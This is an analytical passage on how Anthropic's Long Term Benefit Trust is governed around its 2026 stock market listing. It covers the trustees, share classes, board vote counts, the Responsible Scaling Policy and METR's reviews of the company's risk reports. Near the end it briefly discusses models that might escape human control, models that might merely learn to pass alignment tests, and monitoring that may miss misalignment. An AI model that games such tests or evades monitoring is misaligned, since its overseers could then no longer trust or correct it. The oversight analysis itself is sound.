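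Cuéllar's departure exposed a gap in the rule on financial stakes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, seven months after joining the trust. Trustees cannot own shares while they serve, but evidently they can take a job with the company soon afterwards, and senior managers at such companies usually receive stock. Nothing suggests that the prospect of such a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee, but a future trustee who hopes for one would have a reason not to annoy the managers who might offer it. A waiting period of a year or two would deal with the problem with fairly few drawbacks.

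### Broader judgment or less knowledge of AI safety

Christiano was the only initial trustee whose main work was technical AI safety research. By October 2026, OpenAI's safety committee had that expertise, and the trust had nobody with a comparable background. Anthropic's prospectus still listed AI safety first among the areas of expertise trustees were meant to have.

Anthropic saw the newer appointments as a way to cover AI's many effects. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI would have "significant implications for global health, international security and society as a whole". Fontaine knows national security, and Bernanke led a central bank through the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs has advised the US government on defence and technology and, according to Kahn, has written about making AI-assisted research reproducible. People with established careers and reputations may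 also find it easier to disagree with a powerful company than younger specialists who might later need work in the AI industry.

After Cuéllar left and before Stubbs arrived, Kingston thought that foreign policy and economic disruption were probably well represented, but worried that alignment and the loss of human control over AI were less so. Bernanke's endorsement of a book that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI partly answers this worry, but it doesn't show that he can tell whether a particular test has measured that danger.

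How much this matters depends on what the trustees have to do. Choosing directors requires knowing people more than neural networks, and an economist or a judge may be very good at it. Narasimhan's appointment is a sensible example, since drug companies also have to test products for harm before selling them. The trustees' lack of technical knowledge would matter more if managers and directors approved a model and a few worried engineers disagreed. The trustees would then have to decide whether the board's mistake, if it had made one, was serious enough to justify removing directors. None of the directors they had elected was an AI safety researcher either, so they would need technical advice from outside the trust and the board.

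### The shareholders' failsafe

The most common criticism of the trust between 2024 and 2026 was that shareholders could get rid of it. Anthropic had disclosed in 2023 that "failsafe" provisions allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Trustees and shareholders could also agree on changes, as could trustees and directors until the trustees could elect a majority of the board.

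Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages. AI Lab Watch argued in 2024 that without them nobody could tell whether the trust had any real independence. It pointed out that even if investors never used the override, the threat of it could stop the trustees from doing anything shareholders disliked.

Later that year, AI Lab Watch found some of the voting thresholds in the charter. Until November 2025, changing the trust's rights under the charter required approval from holders of 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own share. After that, it required 85%. An alternative route after November 2025 required approval from holders of 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the earliest investors' preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

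At an 85% threshold, any group with more than 15% of the votes could protect the trust by withholding consent. The alternative route depended on the founders, who had created the trust and would presumably need a strong reason to abolish it. The threshold excluded non-voting preferred stock, and the prospectus later described the company's strategic business partners as the main holders of its non-voting shares. This weakened AI Lab Watch's earlier concern that Amazon and Google held enough stock to make a supermajority easy. Still, the public had no full list of who held which votes, so it could not tell how safe the trust was.

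Amending these parts of the charter also required approval from at least 75% of the directors. On a board of seven, that means six votes, so two directors could have blocked an amendment. AI Lab Watch thought this would strongly protect the trust once the trustees had elected most of the board, and called what it had learned a small positive update. Its main doubt was about the trust agreement, which it had not seen and which might contain an easier way to bypass the trustees.

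Anthropic amended the charter in September 2026, before the listing. According to loops, the new version had no provision that let other shareholders override the trust, and they could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trustees agreed. Anthropic had already disclosed the failsafe, so loops inferred that its rules must be in the trust agreement, which was secret. Someone who read only the charter might have concluded that the trust was permanent. The charter also referred to a secret voting agreement, apparently signed by the trust, which could in principle limit whom the trustees chose as directors.

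Anthropic defends the failsafe by arguing that nobody had tried such a trust before and that this kind of design is rarely right on the first attempt. Without an override, the company might be stuck indefinitely with trustees who fought among themselves, used the company for their own political ends, or elected incompetent directors, because trustees choose their own successors. Raising the threshold over time was a reasonable compromise, as it made the trust easiest to correct when it was new and had the least power.

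The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried goes further and argues that the override, which Fried calls a kill switch, makes the trust workable. In a paper with Idan Reiter, Fried warns that mission guardians whom investors cannot remove may hurt both the business and their own cause. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Fried as saying that the trustees can push the company in a certain direction "but they can't go too far". Fried expected the trustees to back off if investors strongly disliked a plan, but acknowledged that nobody had tested this.

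Fried and AI Lab Watch therefore predict much the same behavior from trustees but disagree about whether it is good. Fried has the better case for everyday disputes over strategy, since trustees who can ignore everybody may do a lot of damage. But trustees who back off when investors badly want a launch are not much use for stopping a dangerous model, because that is when they would be most needed.

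Even so, the failsafe would have been an awkward way to stop directors from delaying a launch. Investors would have had to learn of the dispute, agree on a response and gather 85% of the votes, or whatever the trust agreement required. If the directors wanted only a month of further tests, the tests might have been over before the investors were ready. The failsafe would have been a more serious threat to a year-long delay, or to trustees who had replaced half the board. Whatever the voting threshold, investors could also apply pressure informally, such as by refusing to put in more money, and staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

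### Three years without a published trust agreement

AI Lab Watch objected more to the secrecy than to the override. It accepted that somebody should perhaps be able to overrule the trustees, but could think of no good reason to hide the terms unless they would make Anthropic look bad. That inference is too strong, because private companies rarely publish shareholder agreements and Anthropic may have been following that practice. Unlike most private companies, however, Anthropic cites its agreement as evidence that the public can trust it with a dangerous technology.

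Anthropic could clearly have published the trust agreement. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, publishes the full agreement for its Delaware trust, including amendments. Anthropic could also have released just the percentages, or let an independent lawyer read the agreement and report on it, as AI Lab Watch suggested.

Secrecy about the trust's terms kept employees, customers and legislators from judging how much they could rely on it, and they might not have noticed if Anthropic had weakened it. The secrecy did not directly reduce the trustees' power, since they knew the terms. Even basic facts were hard for outsiders to find. Kingston observed in 2026 that Anthropic was still describing the trust's board majority as something in the future.

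The trust agreement became public only when Anthropic applied to list its shares. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz still reported that the trust's terms were undisclosed. Four days later, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic filed the agreement as one of 33 exhibits to its prospectus, along with an agreement on the founders' new voting control.

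## Anthropic's trust after the stock market listing of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The trust kept its right to elect most of the directors, and the founders gained a majority of the votes on almost everything else that shareholders decide. Anthropic had been preparing the founders' additional voting power since August to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, as reported in The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Until then, the trust had been Anthropic's main protection against investors. The founders' votes now also protect the managers whom the trust's directors supervise.

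### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has split its stock into classes so that owning part of the company is largely separate from having a say in it. It described five of them in its prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, one vote per share, 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
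| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing the trust's directors | No |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of every director the trust does not choose. Buyers in the offering received Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned these buyers they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

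Class N stock keeps Anthropic's biggest business partners out of shareholder votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, which would give them considerable voting power at an ordinary company. Alongside the public offering, Google and six other technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of new stock, all of it Class N. As a Class N holder, Amazon cannot vote for a quicker launch. Class N shares generally become Class A when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to a hedge fund that wanted quicker launches, the fund would get only a portion of the 49.9% of votes that Class A holders share.

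### The founders' share

According to Popular AI, Founder LLC starts with seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan. Ben Mann, another early leader, is not among them, although Anthropic told reporters it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

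At many technology companies, founders hold shares with a fixed number of votes each, such as ten, and their control shrinks when the company issues more stock. The Class F share instead has a fixed percentage of the vote. If there are 10 billion Class A shares, Class F must carry about 10.04 billion votes to make up 50.1% of the total. If Anthropic then issues another 2 billion Class A shares, Class F automatically rises to about 12.05 billion votes and stays at 50.1%. Existing Class A holders bear all the dilution, so an investor with 1 billion Class A shares would drop from 4.99% of the vote to 4.16%.

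The founders have more than 50.1% of the general vote, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. Subtracting the stakes held by the fund, Amazon and Google leaves at most about two-thirds of the shares as Class A. On these figures, the founders own around 15% of Class A and control about 57% of the general vote.

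If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally split in the same proportions as Class A. For example, if 70% of Class A votes support a shareholder proposal but four of the seven founders vote Class F against it, the proposal fails, with about 65% of all votes opposed. If instead three founders support it, three oppose it and one will not take a side, Class F splits 70 to 30 and the proposal passes. A deadlock among the founders would therefore give outside investors the influence that the share structure normally denies them.

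Class F lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, each departure leaves power with fewer people. If only three founders were left, any two of them, possibly the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, would be a majority and could direct more than half of the company's general vote.

Once Class F is gone, Anthropic's directors will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once used such staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace all the directors at one annual meeting. A staggered board could also slow the trust. Under Delaware law, shareholders can normally remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. The trust will need such an exception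 to replace directors quickly over a dangerous launch after the founders have left.

### Counting votes on the board

Zinner, citing the final prospectus, writes that the trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board between them.

The listing gave the founders control of another board seat. Before it, according to loops, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, while investors with preferred stock filled a third seat, held by Yasmin Razavi. The general shareholder vote now decides all three seats, and the founders have a majority of that vote.

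Suppose the board votes on whether to delay a model's release for more tests. Directors are free to disagree with whoever elected them, but in the simplest case the trust's directors want the delay and the other three do not.

| Board | For the delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled, directors split by who elected them | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| All seats filled, one trust-elected director opposes the delay | 3 | 4 | No delay |
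| One trust seat vacant, directors split by who elected them | 3 | 3 | Chief executive breaks the tie |
| One trust seat vacant, one of the other directors supports the delay | 4 | 2 | Delay |

On a full board, the trust's four directors win if they vote together, but the founders' side wins if it persuades one of them. With one trust seat vacant, the trust's remaining directors cannot win alone, and the vote can tie. Under the charter of September 2026, the chief executive could break a tie if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

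A tied motion normally fails, so the tie-break would matter if a release needed the board's approval. Without it, a 3–3 vote would block the launch. If managers had already decided to release the model, a 3–3 vote to stop them would fail even without the tie-break. The rule would matter less in a vote on dismissing Amodei, where his conflict of interest would be obvious.

The board seat was empty on 7 October, but it is unclear whether it was still empty at the listing. In the prospectus filed on 26 October, Anthropic wrote that the trust's directors would make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, which counts empty seats as well as occupied ones. Zinner also counts seats and does not establish that four people occupied them. (The vacancy Zinner mentions is among the trustees, who had filled four of their own five places.) It is also unclear whether the tie-break rule survived,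 because Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, as loops had predicted, and may have rewritten the rule.

According to Zinner, the trust also needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats. If the founders or the other directors could withhold that approval, the trust would fully control only three of the seven seats, and could elect a majority only with the consent of the people it might need to outvote. If the approval is a formality, or belongs to someone with no stake in launches, the trust keeps its 4–3 majority.

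### What the trust may not do

Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust and its trustees have no authority to manage the business day to day or set its strategy. According to Popular AI, their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. The Class T share has no vote on general matters, so the trustees cannot use it to support a shareholder proposal on safety.

The trustees could order neither the release of a particular model, which appears to be a management decision, nor a plan to hold back all models above a certain level of ability, which appears to be a matter of strategy.

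The limits on what trustees may decide do not obviously restrict their reasons for removing a director. Trustees could replace a director who had voted for a reckless launch without claiming to manage the company. They would have to be careful about offering a seat on the condition that the new director stop a specific model, because the managers could reasonably complain that the trustees were running the business.

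### Who can change or end the trust

The trust is well protected against an ordinary change to Anthropic's charter. Under Delaware law, the board must normally approve an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and a class of shareholders gets a separate vote on changes that would harm its special rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could block such a change.

The override that loops expected to find in the trust agreement could instead let others replace the trustees or change the instructions they must follow. That could get around the trust's right to refuse, because the trust would still hold the share but different people or rules would control it.

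AI Lab Watch found the 85% threshold in an earlier charter, written before Anthropic had a Class F share. The trust agreement that Anthropic filed in October may contain different percentages, so the 85% figure may no longer apply. It is still useful for working out how the new share structure affects an override of this kind.

If an override requires a majority of the general vote, outside investors can no longer pass it on their own, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9%. The law professor Jesse Fried defended the override as the investors' check on the trustees, but investors could now use it only if the founders agreed or were deadlocked. This limit would not apply if the agreement leaves Class F out of the count, as the old charter left out the trust's own share.

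With their 57% of the votes, the founders could meet a 55% threshold alone. To meet an 85% threshold, they would still need about 28 more points, or roughly two-thirds of the 43 or so points held by the other Class A holders.

Mowshowitz read the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees' Class E shares do not count in general votes, so for this reading to be right, either changing the trust would probably have to be one of the limited matters on which Class E shareholders vote, or employees would have to own enough Class A shares to make up the difference. The first explanation is more plausible, because Popular AI describes Class E as giving employees votes on "specified protections", and the trust's powers are an obvious thing to protect. That description does not establish that the trust's powers are among those protections, or what proportion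 of employees would have to agree. Mowshowitz's reading is credible, but the public descriptions of Class E do not prove it.

If Anthropic's founders and employees can vote the trust out after the listing, they have a legal way to do what Altman and his supporters on the staff did to OpenAI's board in 2023. Those supporters had no vote, so they threatened to leave. Anthropic employees with a lot of stock might be tempted to vote the trust out if the trustees held up a lucrative model. But a separate employee vote could also protect the trust, because many people join Anthropic out of worry about AI and could refuse to help founders remove trustees for being too cautious. The founders would have to persuade the people who knew most about the model in dispute.

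Anthropic has also planned for the end of the Class T share. KSL quotes the company as wanting to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If somebody with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This is a weaker safeguard than the trust, because directors of a public benefit corporation have wide discretion in balancing that benefit against profit. A hostile owner of the share could choose directors who used that discretion differently.

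### Protection for the mission or for the managers

Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explained that the company created the trust because it thought directors' legal freedom to weigh the public interest against profit was not enough. The company's 2026 prospectus justified the Class F share by describing the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That justification requires investors and the public to trust seven particular people, whereas the trust is supposed to work whoever runs the company.

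The founders do have a better claim to be trusted than most managers. They set up the insulated body that can outvote them on the board, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. Class F also protects against a real danger. Because of it, a group of funds would need the founders' help, or a split among them, to win the three general seats, put proposals to a vote and try to assemble the supermajority needed to change the trust.

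But the trust could already elect most of the board, so its directors could still have outvoted any that investors elected to the other three seats. The main protection that Class F adds for the mission is therefore against an override of the trust. It also protects the managers, because Amodei and his sister no longer have to worry that ordinary shareholders will vote them off the board, even if investors come to think the pair are taking too many risks. Shareholders can push for caution as well as haste, for example after an accident that has hurt the share price.

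The founders' financial interests also differ from the trustees'. Trustees may not own Anthropic stock, while each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A founder who gave away 80% would still have about $4 billion at stake. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% and keep the same say over Class F. This would reduce the financial temptation to launch early, but it would also let founders make decisions about other people's investments with little of their own money at risk.

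The founders' power has limits. Four trust-elected directors acting together could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the Class F share has no vote on that decision. However, they could not keep him off the board, because the founders could elect him to one of the general seats. He would then remain a director, with a large part in the controlling vote and the loyalty of many employees. By contrast, OpenAI's directors removed Altman from their board when they dismissed him.

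Anthropic's managers also have some influence over who joins the trust. Existing trustees choose new ones, but must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls most board seats. According to KSL, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She will therefore learn whom the trustees are considering and can try to change their minds, though the right to notice does not give her a veto.

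Founder control is common among technology companies. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida whose data Lichtenberg cites, found more than one class of stock at 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures may help explain why investors accepted Anthropic's terms. They don't show that founder control causes good performance, since the most sought-after companies can most easily demand control. They also don't measure whether a company released its products safely.

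Governance specialists have treated Anthropic's arrangement as an open question. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita discussed the prospectus as an "experiment in corporate governance". Popular AI thought the structure protected long-term research and concentrated authority in a small group. Mowshowitz expected the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them had left. He thought the trust still looked "like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

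The concern about concentrated authority is stronger for the next few years, and the argument for a shield weakens as founders leave. Today the trust can check the founders only if it fills its seats, its directors agree and nobody uses an override. After Class F lapses, the trust will be the most powerful voter by a wide margin and will face less risk from the founders. But public investors will regain most of the general vote and may find it easier to reach whatever threshold the trust agreement sets.

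Anthropic must meet its financial commitments whatever its share structure. Zinner reports that these total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale. It could therefore pay for several months' delay of a model without raising more money, but it could not withhold its best products for years without finding another way to meet those commitments.

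Suppliers' contracts also matter more than their lack of votes. The contracts set out when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Google has made another $10 billion available to Anthropic on certain conditions, and AMD will buy up to $2.5 billion more stock as Anthropic receives and installs its chips. A director weighing a long delay would have to consider these terms, no matter who elected that director. Zinner is right, though, that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to press for anything.

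## What Anthropic's trust has done about model releases

There is no public case of Anthropic's trust stopping or delaying a model that the company's managers wanted to release. In April 2026, trustees reportedly encouraged the managers to limit the release of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, but the managers seem to have wanted the limit themselves. The trustees elect most of the directors but cannot order the company to stop a launch. Their part in a release therefore depends mainly on what Anthropic tells them, when, and whether it needs their agreement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how the company judges the risks of its models and the safeguards they need, sets out much of this.

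### Who decides under the current policy

Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in Anthropic's prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for managers to defer to the board.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is good enough, and about any release that depends on it. The officer is an employee who also runs the policy day to day and decides how to interpret it. This version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still identified it as current on 2 December, after the stock market listing.

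The two officers work from a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Specialists at the company draft it, and colleagues check it for gaps. Once the officers have approved the report, they must promptly send the board and the trust their decision, the report and the colleagues' criticisms. The trustees therefore might not officially receive a report until after the decision it was meant to inform.

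| Matter | Who decides | The trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a Risk Report is adequate, and the release plans that follow | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the decision, the report and staff criticism afterwards |
| Going ahead mainly because competitors already pose similar risks | The two officers, the board and the trust | Must approve the report |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Managers or the trust | Can require one, public or private |
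| Choice of outside reviewers | Managers, after consulting the board | Must approve the choice |
| Changes to the policy | The board, on a proposal from the two officers | The board must consult it |
| Training, tests and safeguards between reports | Managers | Gets regular briefings |

The trust's narrow right to approve certain reports is the closest thing it has to a veto. Suppose a new model could help a small group make a biological weapon. Managers need the trust's approval if they argue in the report that three competitors already sell models just as dangerous, so Anthropic's would add little, but not if they argue that their safeguards keep the danger low. Because managers oversee the writing of the report, they largely choose which argument to make. If they relied on the safeguards, a trustee who found these unconvincing could complain, ask for an outside review or, in the end, help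 to replace directors, but would have no approval to withhold.

An outside review can also take about five weeks. Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and it asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. The policy doesn't require managers to postpone a launch during that time, so the trustees could receive the review after the model is already in use. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviewers finish before the board and the trust look at a report, and may make this a requirement.

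Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for every launch, either. Its August 2026 report covered its models as of 15 July, so it left out Claude Opus 5, which the company released later. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it must publish a separate analysis, but it does not have to give it to the trustees first. For a model in internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days after managers conclude that the model is significantly riskier than earlier ones.

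Employees who think the company is breaking the policy can report it anonymously. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and another executive are among those who receive these reports, and a director can take complaints about the officer. The board gets a quarterly update. The trust has no stated role in this process, so an employee would probably reach the trustees only through a director or by contacting them privately.

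### From a promise to stop to a judgement about risk

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The board approved the tests for dangerous abilities in advance. Anthropic ended this advance approval in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often for the board to keep approving them. The trust already had a right to be consulted on changes to the policy, but it had no say over whether a particular model was safe enough.

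Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the old commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide standards alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

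Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, listed this change among his reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that the company needed the flexibility.

Under the old commitment, a trustee could have pointed to a missing safeguard and asked managers why the launch was going ahead. Now the trustee has to argue that managers have misjudged the overall risk, which is much harder for an economist or a foreign policy expert.

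The February version gave the trust a say over an exception that the same version created. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the board and the trust must approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on the risks other companies pose. By Anthropic's own account, the earlier policy had applied regardless of what other companies did.

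The trustees' opinion of the revision is unknown. The board had to consult them, but Anthropic's published history of the policy doesn't include their view. The revision came at an awkward time for the trust, because two trustees had left in January and one of the remaining three had joined that month. Three of the six directors probably owed their seats to the trust, so at least one of those three likely supported the revision. The trustees may have supported it too, or they may have objected and then not pursued the objection.

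Anthropic gave the trust more useful rights on 29 April 2026, when it let the trustees request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and formally required regular briefings. The board must consult the trustees before withdrawing these rights, but it doesn't need their consent. Withdrawing them would be odd when the trust elects most of the board, but the rights are less secure than the trust's one share, which the charter protects.

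### How the trustees work

According to press accounts, the trustees meet every week, see Anthropic's managers regularly and hear about launches in advance. That is a lot of contact for part-time overseers; a typical company's directors might meet once a quarter.

The advance notice is the most valuable part, because the policy guarantees briefings on plans and risks but not notice before each launch. How much it helps depends on how long it is. Two weeks would give the trustees time to discuss a launch at two meetings, question the people who tested the model and talk to the directors they elected. If they had only two days, they could read a summary but would have to trust that it was fair.

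Even so, trustees who hear only managers' presentations could know about every launch and still miss a problem with one. Much therefore depends on how inquisitive the five trustees are. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that picking them was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding unknown software flaws and working out how to exploit them, and criminals could have bought it too. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it to selected organisations that build or defend important software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic later reported that defenders had used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, which suggests what attackers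 might have found.

Trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release. If they did, this is the only publicly known case of the trust taking a position on a particular launch, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic has published no minutes or letter from the trustees, so outsiders cannot tell whether they proposed the limit, improved it or agreed to a plan that managers had already made. The trustees, directors and managers who know what was said all look better if the trust appears to work.

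Managers seem to have favoured the limit anyway. In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei listed the delay of Mythos among the things Anthropic had done for safety at a high commercial cost. Mowshowitz agreed that these things had been costly, but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did. If Mythos was one of those cases, the trustees' encouragement mattered even less.

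The trustees were also in a poor position to insist. There were only three of them, they had not yet filled their fourth seat on the board, and they had no formal right to an outside review until the end of the month. If Amodei had wanted to sell Mythos to everyone, they would have had to persuade him not to or fill that seat quickly.

The trustees' encouragement may still have helped, because a chief executive with impatient customers can hold back a model more easily when the trustees support him. Anthropic also gave the trust more rights three weeks later, which suggests that managers did not resent its involvement. But when managers welcome the trustees' advice, we learn little about what would happen if they rejected it.

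A better test would be a case in which a trust refused to approve a Risk Report, demanded an outside review over managers' objections or replaced a director because of a launch. No such case is public. The pause in general releases that Amodei announced on 30 November does not count, because the chief executive again announced the restraint. Managers may quietly drop plans the trustees dislike, in which case the trust could have considerable influence that outsiders don't see, but it is equally possible that the trustees have never pressed a serious objection.

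Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He may well mean it, but the trust would be needed if the evidence changed and he had not yet changed his mind. The trustees would then have to be able to read that evidence for themselves.

### What an overseer would need to know

METR, one of the research groups that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Anthropic based its assessment on eight main claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment.

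In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, not that they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

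In a release decision, the reason a model is judged safe matters as much as the judgment itself. If a model is safe because it is too weak to do much harm, its successor may not be safe, even though the same tests could give the same reassuring results. A trustee who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this risk.

METR's reviewers worked from the internal version of the report, which contained examples Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to believe the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

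Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Policy lets outside reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, so the trust probably did not request this review under the policy.

The trustees should have been able to see the withheld examples. The policy entitles them to the underlying report, and at least 200 employees receive it unredacted. Whether the trustees read the examples, and what they thought of them, is not public. An example that alarms an AI safety specialist may look like a minor lapse to someone who does not know what good monitoring should catch.

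METR has also examined Anthropic's claims about the risk that automated research could speed up AI development faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. On the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had crossed such a threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

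These doubts make the trust's right of approval look weaker still. Managers need the trustees' approval only if they accept that AI is creating high risk across the industry and justify going ahead by comparison with competitors. As long as they conclude that the risk is low, they can decide alone. METR has mostly agreed with that conclusion but has repeatedly found the supporting argument inadequate, and the trustees have no vote on whether the argument is good enough.

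No standard test would settle such a disagreement. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. A trustee therefore can't just check that a model passed, and needs someone to explain how the result might be misleading.

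The public is badly placed to do this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Confidentiality is no barrier to the trustees, at least in principle, because their purpose gives them a good claim to see evidence that must be kept from competitors.

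The trustees also have experts nearby to consult. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that since 15 October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as the company's own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic can redact confidential information from their risk analysis but cannot veto its publication. The policy does not require METR to brief the trustees, but the trustees could use their right to a private review to ask METR, or another group they approve, about the evidence missing from the public reports, preferably before managers set a launch date.

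## Older tests of mission-bound control: Ben & Jerry's, Hershey, Danish foundations and DeepMind

No outsider has seen the insulated oversight bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic overrule managers who badly wanted to release a model. Similar bodies in other industries have fought their opponents in public. The closest parallel is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried in 2021 to stop sales of its ice cream in one part of the world. Within a year its owner, Unilever, had arranged for those sales to continue indefinitely.

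### The board that Unilever could not dismiss

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for progressive politics as well as ice cream. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 Unilever bought the company. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) describe this board in detail in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

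The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and nine belonged to independent "Class I" directors, who chose their own successors. Only a majority of the Class I directors could remove one of them.

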